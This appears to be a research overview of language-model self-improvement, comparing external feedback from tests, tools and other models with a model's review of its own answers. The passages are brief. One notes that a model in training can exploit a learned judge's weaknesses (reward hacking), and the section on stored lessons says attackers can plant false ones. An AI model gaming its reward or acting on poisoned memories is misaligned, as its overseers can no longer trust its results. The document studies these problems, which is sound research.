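# Self-improvement of language models: external feedback compared with the model's own judgement

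## What is self-improvement, and when is feedback external?

Self-improvement methods use a language model's own outputs to produce better ones. The model writes an answer, the answer gets feedback, and then either the answer or the model is changed. The feedback may come from outside, such as from a person or a suite of tests, or from the model's review of its own draft. Researchers disagree about how much a model can improve using only its own judgement, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as the model's own judgement.

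### Sampling, voting and training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software draws one piece, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) thus define a probability distribution over whole answers. Each answer is a sample from that distribution, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next.

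This is still true of the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in sets of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The chance that all sixteen answers to a set (four per variant) were right averaged only 85.8%, yet at least one of the sixteen was right in every set. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the sample is not neutral.

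Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. When pass@k is much higher than pass@1, the model could do better without learning anything new if there were a way to pick out its correct answers. The simplest way is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent of several sampled answers. This works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 40% of samples are correct and the rest are spread over dozens of different mistakes, the vote is nearly always right, but if 50% share one mistake, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

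Training can change a model's probability distribution over answers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which makes similar answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training raises the probability of answers with high rewards. The reward often comes from a verifier, which is any procedure that decides whether an answer is acceptable. A formal verifier, such as a proof checker, accepts only answers that meet the stated specification. A judge is a model that scores or compares answers, and its verdicts are not guaranteed to be right.

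### Where the signal comes from, and what changes

Feedback is external when information about an answer's quality comes from outside the model, whether from a person, another model, a tool, a test, a proof checker or an environment the model acts in. It is internal when the model itself provides that information through a critique, a score, its confidence or the agreement among its samples.

Self-improvement methods also differ in what they change. Some change only the current answer, so the gain disappears when the conversation ends. Others change a text that persists, such as a memory of past attempts or a standing prompt, but leave the weights as they were. Others change the weights, which affects every later question. The methods below are classified by both criteria.

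| What changes | External feedback | Internal feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The current answer | Repairing a program after a failed test | Self-Refine, in which the model critiques and rewrites its draft; majority vote |
| A memory or prompt that persists | Reflexion, in which the model keeps written notes on failed attempts | Standing instructions that the model rewrites after reviewing its own work |
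| The weights | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer; reinforcement learning from human preferences | Label-free reinforcement learning, in which confidence or a majority vote sets the reward; Constitutional AI, in which the model applies principles that people wrote |

Papers differ on which parts of this table count as "self-improvement". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes the whole table, because it defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, with "better" defined by some evaluator. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the top row, because it counts only changes that outlast the task.

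In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, an overview from March 2026, Yang, Xerri and colleagues require that the loop run without continuing human annotation or correction and that each round build on the last. They use "self" to mean automated, so they allow outside verifiers, reward models and even teacher models. A model that trains on proofs graded by a proof checker therefore qualifies. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) applies a stricter rule to one of its methods and excludes learning from a stronger model. Because usage varies, saying that a model "improved itself" leaves open whether anything outside it graded the answers.

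### One programming task, five signals

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Its draft sorts the list and returns the element just past the halfway point. This works for lists of odd length but not even length. For 1, 2, 3, 4, the function returns 3, but the median is 2.5.

A person who reads the draft can comment that an even-length list needs the average of the two middle values, which identifies both the fault and the fix. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such comments help in a small study with GPT-4, then a leading model. The model received its own failing programs and the error messages, plus an explanation of the fault written either by itself or by a human programmer. With its own explanations, 33.3% of the repaired programs passed the tests, compared with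 52.6% with the human ones. The size of that gap is specific to a 2023 model, but the design is still useful because the model had the test results in both cases and only the explanation differed.

A failing test contains less information: it gives the input, the function's output and the correct output, and the model has to find the cause. But it still gives the model new information about the program. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) separates the effect of this information from the effect of seeing the code again. Small code models with fixed weights received the failing code, the results of running it, both, neither, or placebo text in the same layout. The improvement came from comparison with an external counterexample rather than from a second look at the code.

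Another model's critique might point to the even-length case, or it might object to the variable names. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, faulty programs with different kinds of feedback. Test results led to a correct repair in 57.9% of cases. A critique from a small model that had not seen the correct solution led to one in only 48.8%, below the 53.1% for a fixed sentence stating that the code was wrong. The figure rose to 62.9% when the reviewing model had seen the solution, so a critique's value depended on what the reviewer knew.

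The model's own critique comes from the same weights that produced the mistake and adds no new facts about the program, even though it looks the same as external feedback. If the model tends to overlook even-length lists when writing code, it may well overlook them when reviewing it. Any gain has to come from errors that the model misses while drafting but detects on review.

Agreement among samples needs no critique at all. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, sampled 64 programs per problem, ran them all on the same inputs without looking at the correct outputs, and chose the program whose outputs most often matched the others'. The score of program *i* is

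S(i) = Σ_{j≠i} Σ_k 1[o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}],

where o_{i,k} is its output on input *k* and the bracket counts 1 for a match. In the median example, if most of the 64 programs return 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, a program that returns 3 loses points. On a set of competition problems a small model's average sample was right 30.8% of the time and the chosen program 41.2%. For 48.9% of the problems at least one of the 64 was fully correct, so the vote recovered more than half of what a perfect selector could have gained. Even this signal was not wholly internal. The inputs came from the benchmark, and the procedure discarded programs that crashed.

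### Hard cases

One method can mix both kinds of feedback, as the crashed programs suggest. It helps to ask which facts about the answer came from something other than the model's weights.

Oracle labels, the known correct answers to test questions, are the clearest example of outside information that is easy to miss. In some experiments the model writes every critique itself, but the researchers use the labels to decide when it should stop revising. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a round of review fixes 9 of the 30 wrong answers but spoils 10 of the right ones. The score falls to 69. If the labels are used to stop revision wherever the answer is already right, the score rises to 79. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found this stopping rule in a published study of computer tasks. They call such designs unrealistic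 because a user who has the correct answer doesn't need the model. The fixed sentence in *FeedbackEval* is somewhat similar, because the researchers already knew that every program was faulty. The stopping rule can be legitimate in programming, however, when the tests come with the task, as they did for Olausson and colleagues, because stopping once the tests pass uses only information a real user would have.

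When a model writes tests and a computer runs them, the feedback is only partly external, because the computer determines what the program returns but the model supplies the expected value. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5, but if the model expects 3, a faulty function that returns 3 will pass. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes two ways such tests can mislead. A test may miss the bug, so that faulty code counts as correct, or it may require a wrong output and send the repair in the wrong direction. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), some correct programs failed tests that the model had written. A crash, however, indicates a problem whatever output the model expected.

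A second copy of the same model has the same weights, so its review is internal feedback even in a separate session. A fresh session could still help by removing the conversation in which the error arose. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a finding by Tsui that 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the same text came from someone else, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. But a later paper by Song, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found little benefit in reviews of 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. A fresh session raised F1, a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

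Adding a different model helped more, as two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by another model found 56.7%. That combination did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gain came from using a different reviewer or a better one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or share a developer. Another model's critique is therefore external feedback, but its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent reviewer.

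In methods such as Constitutional AI, people write the principles and the model judges whether an answer meets them, so the standard is external but the judgement is internal. Kamoi and colleagues object that, in the revision experiments, nobody had told the model to avoid harmful content in its first draft. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model this instruction only when it revises.

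### How surveys draw the line

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) separates human from automated feedback, then divides automated feedback into self-feedback and external feedback from other models, tools, knowledge sources or metrics. It also sorts methods by whether correction happens during training, while the model is generating an answer, or after it has finished. Kamoi and colleagues cover only revision at the time of use. They distinguish intrinsic feedback, which comes from prompting the same model, from external information and from feedback by models fine-tuned for the purpose. Their definition excludes majority voting because it selects an answer without revising any.

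The surveys classify some methods differently. Pan and colleagues list the language model as Reflexion's source of feedback, and Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (2025), also classify Reflexion under internal feedback. Kamoi and colleagues put its game and programming experiments under external tools, and some of its question-answering experiments under oracle labels. The model writes Reflexion's notes itself, but after an environment, a program run or a known answer has revealed a failure. Pan and colleagues also list the language model as the source of feedback in STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning but keeps only reasoning that reaches the known correct answer. Kamoi and colleagues' approach is the better guide to whether a model can improve without outside information, because it classifies feedback by where the information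 comes from rather than by whether the model wrote the text.

### What "without supervision" leaves in place

Researchers often describe methods with internal feedback as unsupervised, label-free or data-free. Usually this means that nobody supplied correct answers during the procedure. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and *Continually self-improving AI* presents evidence that strong reasoning is latent in the weights and that very few examples bring it out. People also write the questions and the instruction to check the work, and they choose an answer format, because a vote needs answers that a program can compare, such as a single final number. Launer and colleagues had to compare the outputs of programs because matching the programs' text would not work.

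*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) shows how much the label can leave out. The method needs no training data, but it starts from a pretrained model, and in the experiments a separate reward model scored the answers. The paper acknowledges that the quality of the reward model's judgement limits the result.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started two networks from random weights. One wrote small programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' outputs. With more computation, the second network became steadily better at predicting real text, images and speech, even though it had not been trained on any of them. However, the researchers used its performance on web text and DNA sequences to choose the learning rate and other settings.

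### An ordering of signals by reliability

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and arranged the signals in four levels. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers are at the top because they are sound by construction. Execution feedback from tests and compilers is second. It is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges are third. They are limited by their own competence, and a model in training can learn to exploit their weaknesses. The model's confidence and the agreement among its samples are at the bottom, as the easiest signals to obtain and to game. The lower levels apply to more tasks, since a model can attach a confidence to any answer but few answers come with a proof that a machine can check.

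They observe that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement tends to occur with the most reliable signals, and call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". This caution is justified because a single annotator classified the papers, and because the best checkers exist mainly in mathematics and programming, so the kind of task varies along with the kind of signal.

The ordering also ranks how far a verdict can be trusted, but a more trustworthy verdict doesn't always help more with a repair. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, messages from automatic code-checking tools led to a correct repair in 49.2% of cases, fewer than when the model was told only that the code was wrong. Comments from a model that had seen the solution led to more correct repairs than test results did. A code checker can correctly report an unused variable and still miss an error such as using only one middle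 value to compute the median of an even-length list.

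## How do tools, tests and environments help a model revise its answers?

A failed test or a search result gives a model information it did not have when it wrote its answer. Several methods from 2023 use such information to revise answers without changing the model's weights, and they raised scores on many tasks. But every revision is also another attempt, which sometimes succeeds even without feedback. Later experiments have tried to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of trying again.

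### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop with three components. The actor, a prompted language model, attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure. A third component, also a language model, reads the attempt and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The note goes into a memory, which the actor reads before its next attempt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The memory usually holds only one to three notes, because they have to fit into the actor's prompt.

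The median function from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose the actor first writes:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

A test calls the function on 1, 2, 3, 4 and expects 2.5, but the function returns 3. The model writes a note: a list of even length has two middle values, so the function should average them. The second attempt follows the note:

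```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) // 2
```

This returns 2, because `//` rounds down in Python. After a second note, the model replaces the last `//` with `/`, the function returns 2.5, and the test passes. The function still crashes on an empty list, but no test covers that case, so the loop stops.

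Shinn and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of task, each with a different evaluator. One was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, such as examining a mug under a desk lamp. Its main evaluator was a simple handwritten rule that triggered a restart if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. That was 22 percentage points higher than the completion rate of an agent that restarted under the same rule but wrote no notes, so retrying can't explain the gain.

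In one failed trial, the agent picked up the mug but went to the wrong desk to use the lamp. It wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and succeeded in the next trial. The agent had learned the lamp's location from the environment, and the note was useful because each trial started in the same room.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the known correct one. On 100 questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80% when it was given the relevant passages, and from 39% to 51% when it had to search for them. Agents that retried without notes solved none of the questions they had failed at first. Including the previous attempt in the prompt helped, and adding a written note raised accuracy by another 8 points.

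Shinn and colleagues say the agent corrects its mistakes without access to the correct answer. That is true of the actor, but the evaluator used the correct answers as oracle labels to decide when to stop. The next section covers a later re-test without the labels.

In HumanEval, the model has to write short Python functions from descriptions. GPT-4 revised its programs using up to six tests that it had written itself and a computer ran, and its score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, its score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, probably because the tests were worse. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed all the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the loop more often stopped at a faulty program. Of the programs that failed the tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider this less harmful, because the model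 may recognise that the test is wrong and leave the program alone.

They also tested the method with parts removed, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own and 68% with both tests and notes. With only tests it stayed at 60%, and with only notes it fell to 52%, apparently because it could not tell when a program was already right and kept editing it. Eight points is only four problems, so these differences are uncertain. Still, they don't support the claim in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey that credits the 91% on HumanEval to "verbal self-reflection alone".

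Reflexion did not help with every task or model. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no improvement and its notes were unhelpful. They suggest the task required more varied exploration than the agent could manage. A weaker open model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without the method.

### Self-Debug and CRITIC

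*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) added a step in which the model explains its own code. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model describes in plain language what the program does. The model then receives feedback on whether the program is right, from tests if the task includes them and otherwise from its own comparison of the explanation with the task. Programmers call the human version rubber duck debugging, because explaining code line by line, even to a rubber duck, often exposes the mistake.

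The prompt used to teach the model this procedure included a database question about which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order status. The first query finds customers with either status. The model's explanation of this query therefore contains "or" where the question has "both", and the model notices the mismatch. The second query looks for a single order with both statuses, which is impossible, so it returns an empty table. The third query correctly lists the customers with each status and keeps those on both lists. The model found the first mistake by rereading its own work. For the second, it also had the empty table as external feedback.

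On Spider, a benchmark of database questions without tests, Self-Debug improved accuracy by 2–3%, and by 9% on the hardest questions. It improved accuracy by up to 12% on two benchmarks with tests, MBPP and one on translating C++ into Python. It could also match or beat systems that sampled more than ten times as many programs. In one variant, the model predicted step by step what the computer would do when running the program, so the resulting trace contained no outside information.

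*CRITIC* (2023) extends the idea to tools in general, such as search engines and code interpreters. The model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool, writes a critique based on the tool's output and revises the draft. It stops when it judges the answer correct in a critique, or after a set number of rounds. The method needs no extra training, only worked examples in the prompt. A search engine can supply a fact that the model never learned and so could not find by rereading its draft. The model still has to interpret what the tool returns, and Tayal and colleagues identify misinterpretation as the main way that tool-based critique fails. For example, the model can attribute an accurate error message to the wrong part of the program.

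### Would another try do as well?

Tests can help even if the model never sees their results. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. Five independent attempts will include at least one correct program with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and tests can then pick it out. To show that reading the feedback helps, an experiment has to compare revision with the same number of fresh attempts.

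In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repairing failed programs with writing fresh ones. Their models wrote a set of first drafts and then repaired each failing draft a fixed number of times. The baseline was as many fresh programs as the drafts and repairs could total. On 300 programming problems, GPT-4 with 10 drafts and one repair of each failing draft had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each failing draft, its pass rate was only 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Increasing the share of first drafts consistently helped, probably because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

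The benefit also depended on the problems and on who explained the errors. GPT-3.5 gained little overall, but its pass rate on competition-level problems was up to 34% higher than the baseline's. When a stronger model explained the errors to a weaker one, repair beat fresh sampling at every budget. Weak diagnosis of errors therefore seems to have been what limited repair, at least for those models.

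Chen, Wang and Qu highlight two controlled studies from 2026 that examine why feedback helps. One is *Falsification, Not Exposure*, the placebo-controlled study of small code models mentioned in the previous section. It covered 290 model-problem pairs in which all eight of the model's earlier attempts had failed. In each condition, the model wrote four more programs. A pair counted as solved if at least one program passed both the ordinary tests and extra tests that appeared in no prompt.

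| What the model received besides the task | Pairs solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh samples) | 26 |
| Its failing program and the failed test cases | 26 |
| Only an instruction that its solution had failed and it should write a different one | 23 |
| The failed test cases without the program | 15 |
| Its failing program and generic advice (the placebo) | 11 |
| Its failing program alone | 8 |

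The content of the feedback did matter when the prompt included the model's failing program. Real test cases led to 22 solutions that the placebo missed, while the placebo led to only seven that the test cases missed. But showing the model its failing program had reduced the number of solutions from 26 to 8, and the test cases only made up for that loss. Seeing a wrong program may lead the model to repeat the same mistake. However, the prompts with code were about three times as long, so length could be part of the cause.

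Fresh sampling and full feedback solved the same number of pairs, but each solved 20 that the other did not. A retrospective analysis suggested that feedback was better when the failing program already passed at least a third of the tests. But in follow-up experiments on these near misses, the two most promising kinds of feedback did no better than placebos.

The advantage of real test cases over the placebo also reversed in a second sample of 60 pairs, though only four pairs differed between the two conditions. The placebo is also a weak control because generic advice doesn't look much like a list of test cases. The follow-up *Form, Not Content?* (2026) introduces a closer control in which some models receive error information from a different task. The largest model in either study had only 1.5 billion weights, and larger models may well make better use of test results.

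The second controlled study, *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026), used 13 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion weights. One model, the student, had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a checker ended the exchange as soon as an answer was right. After each wrong answer, the student received no comment, a comment it had written itself in the role of teacher, or a comment from another model. The table gives the average accuracy after ten attempts, and its last column shows the results with the best teacher for each student.

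| Task set | Retry without comments | Student's own comments | Best teacher's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Retrying without comments accounted for a large part of the improvement, raising accuracy by 7.6 to 20.7 points over the first attempt. The students' own comments added at most 8.7 points to that, while the best teachers' comments added 9.6 to 16.6. The last column is somewhat higher than a user could expect, because it shows the best of many teachers, chosen after the results were known. The middle column includes some external feedback, because on Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1 the teacher saw information from the checker, such as which test had failed, even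 when the teacher and the student were the same model.

The identity of the student, the model receiving the comments, explained 77% to 97% of the variation in accuracy gains across pairs, while the identity of the teacher, the model writing them, explained only 1% to 12%. This is consistent with Olausson and colleagues' finding that better explanations made a large difference. The students in the 2026 study ranged from very weak to strong, which left a smaller share of the total variation for teachers to explain, but the gap between the best and worst teacher for a given student could still be large.

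Skill at solving problems also did not always predict skill at teaching. In 29% to 41% of comparisons, the teacher that was worse at the problems got better results from the student. Using feedback well also seems to be a separate ability from solving problems. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four task sets, but Gemma usually gained more from the comments and finished ahead.

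When a program fails a test, starting again is sometimes more useful than revising it. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, built an agent for puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The agent proposes a rule, writes a program for it and runs the program on the example grids. It solved 57.5% of 400 puzzles, with two submissions allowed for each. Preventing it from revising programs that failed on the examples lowered the score by only 0.75 points, while letting it look for a new rule raised the score to 67.25%. The version that could look for a new rule cost about two and a half times as much per puzzle, so part of its advantage may come from more searching. But the result fits the placebo study, since editing a program can't help much if the rule behind it is wrong.

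### When good feedback doesn't lead to a fix

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models could improve their answers with nearly ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a full solution if one was available, and explained where the attempt had gone wrong. It was told not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it did. The model being tested had up to ten tries and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

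Detailed feedback helped much more than simply saying that the answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 points, to 73.3%. Yet all the models levelled off, usually after two to four rounds of rapid improvement. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy a model would reach if it fully used the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15–25% below this ceiling on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

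For each problem that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong after ten tries, another model, o4-mini, labelled the cause of the failure. Human annotators agreed with its labels in 96% of the cases they checked. Depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, 62.8% to 100% of the failures were cases of "feedback resistance", in which Claude did not apply clear and accurate feedback. Most of the others involved poor feedback.

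The term "resistance" describes what happened without explaining it. A solver might disregard a correction, or it might accept the correction but lack the skill to apply it. There are signs of both. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after feedback that they were wrong, although they could easily have made progress by eliminating those options. On multiplication with unfamiliar rules, no model got above 20% even after ten tries, which looks more like a lack of skill.

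Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between these failures and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Making the solver's answers more random helped little. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any already found to be wrong helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. That filter uses only the fact that earlier answers were wrong and ignores the explanations, so the solvers had not fully used even the simplest part of the feedback.

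The solvers in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so the shortfall may be different for current models. Cupiał and colleagues tested newer models and still found large differences in how well they used feedback. Training on execution results, which a later section covers, is one way to improve this ability.

### What can persist

Reflexion's note about the desk lamp helps only with that task in that room. For feedback on one task to help with another, the system has to store a more general lesson and retrieve it when it is relevant. Tayal and colleagues divide stored material into raw records of past attempts, general rules drawn from them, and reusable procedures. ExpeL, for example, extracts rules by comparing successful and failed attempts, while Voyager builds a library of programs that it can run again.

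Such a reusable procedure, often called a skill, typically consists of written instructions and code that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Chen, Wang and Qu report that, on the SkillsBench benchmark, skills written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models produced no measurable gain. One possible reason is that people can write down things the model doesn't know, while a model writing from its existing knowledge adds little that it couldn't have worked out anyway.

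If that explanation is right, models should write better skills when they can learn from an agent's attempts to use them. Some newer systems take this approach. SkillRevise, for instance, starts with an imperfect skill and revises it using records of how the agent performed with it.

Storing lessons also makes mistakes last longer. Unlike a bad revision, which affects one answer, a bad note or skill can affect every task that uses it, and a shared library can spread it to other agents. Tayal and colleagues add that stored lessons can go out of date and that attackers can plant false ones.

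The risk is greater when the feedback is noisy. A trading agent may lose money because its strategy is flawed or because the market happened to move against it. If it rewrites its instructions after every loss, it may save lessons based on bad luck. Chen, Wang and Qu describe SHARP, a trading system that can change only a structured set of written rules, so that people can inspect and reverse each change.

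## Can a model correct its own answers by reviewing them?

When no test or tool can check an answer, a model can still reread it and look for mistakes. Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from this kind of self-correction. A re-test later that year traced some of the best-known gains to oracle labels, which reveal whether an answer is correct, or to poor first prompts. It also found that unaided review usually lowered scores on reasoning problems. Researchers have since studied which tasks and models are exceptions.

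### Self-Refine

In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, the same model drafts an answer, critiques the draft, and rewrites it using the critique, with a separate prompt for each step. The model repeats the critique and rewrite until it finds nothing more to change or reaches a fixed number of rounds. Its weights stay the same, and the prompts contain worked examples.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reprints one of these examples, which asks for the price of one cup if twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each. The draft is a short program that sets the price of a cup equal to the price of a plate. The critique covers the program a few lines at a time and marks the lines about plates as correct and the line about cups as wrong. The rewrite subtracts $1,200 from the plates' total cost of $36,000 and divides by 240 cups, which gives $145.

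In this example, the model is told in the prompt that the program contains an error before the critique begins. That helps if the draft is wrong, but it may lead the model to make needless changes to a correct one.

With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Self-Refine scored 5 to 40 percentage points higher than a single draft on tasks including dialogue and constrained writing. With Codex, an older programming model, it improved code generation by up to 13 points.

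### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues broke the review into smaller questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and corrects the draft where the new answers contradict it. In one example, ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. The question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" produced the answer Chicago, so the final list left her out.

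In the better versions of the method, the model answers the questions without seeing its draft, because it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes when the draft is in the prompt. The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The table shows the best version for each task.

| Task | Measure | First draft | After verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing people by profession and birthplace | Listed names that are correct | 17% | 36% |
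| Listing members of a Wikipedia category | Listed items that are correct | 12% | 22% |
| Questions with several answers | F1 | 39% | 48% |
| Writing biographies | Stated facts that a checking model found supported | 55.9% | 71.4% |

On the lists and biographies, the model improved its answers mainly by deleting errors. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, with roughly nine correct facts in both versions. On the questions with several answers, however, the model also found more of the correct answers.

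The method works because a model can sometimes answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer answer. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. To list politicians from a city, the model has to recall people given the city, while to check a name it has to recall the city given the person, which seems to be easier.

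Open questions led to better results than yes/no questions, and in some examples ChatGPT agreed with a claim whether it was true or false.

Review could not supply facts that the model lacked. The verified biographies scored higher overall than those from Perplexity, a system with web search, but Perplexity did better on very rare facts.

### The 2023 re-test

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined self-correction methods with reported gains on reasoning tasks in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again based on the review, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used oracle labels to stop the process once an answer was right, as the earlier studies had done. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

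The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They also used the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion study, this time without supporting passages or search.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Review with oracle labels | One round without labels | Two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
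| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

With the labels, every score rose. Without them, every score was lower after two rounds than at the start.

On multiple-choice questions, the labels can produce a large gain without any useful review. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of those errors on average, raising the score to about 88%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with its reviews.

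Two other models also did worse after review. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds, and Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt with these models, including one that said the answer might be correct or incorrect, but none raised either model's score on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA.

Some of the declines are too small to mean much. To save money, the researchers tested every model except GPT-3.5 on samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA. On GSM8K, GPT-4 answered 13 fewer questions correctly after review, but GPT-4-Turbo answered only three fewer. The lack of any gain across models and prompts is stronger evidence against review than the exact size of the losses.

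Review did fix some answers. In one GSM8K problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. She has invited 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, for a total of $18. On review, it identified the repeated reduction and corrected the answer to $24.

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its GSM8K answers, it changed more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, so asking a model to look for problems may push it towards one of them.

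They also offer an intuitive explanation. If the first prompt is well designed, the first answer should already be the best the model can produce from it. A request for review adds text to the prompt but no information about the problem, and the extra text may lead the model to a worse answer. This explanation is less convincing for tasks such as the lists above, where a model can answer a narrow question better than a broad one.

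### Weak first prompts and debate

Huang and colleagues also criticised how researchers had compared self-correction with a single attempt. Their example was CommonGen-Hard, a task from the Self-Refine experiments in which the model must write a coherent passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that the passage had to include every concept, but the review prompt asked the model to find the missing ones.

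In the original experiment, review raised the share of concepts covered from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts with a later version of GPT-3.5, and the share rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added an instruction to the first prompt to include all the concepts, the first draft covered 81.8% after one call to the model, more than review had reached after seven. Reviewing that draft lowered the share to 75.1%.

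Kamoi and colleagues found related problems in other Self-Refine tasks. Some prompts for the first draft contained unsuitable examples, such as ones with the wrong target label, while the review prompts used suitable ones. Part of the apparent self-correction therefore came from fixing problems that the first prompts had caused.

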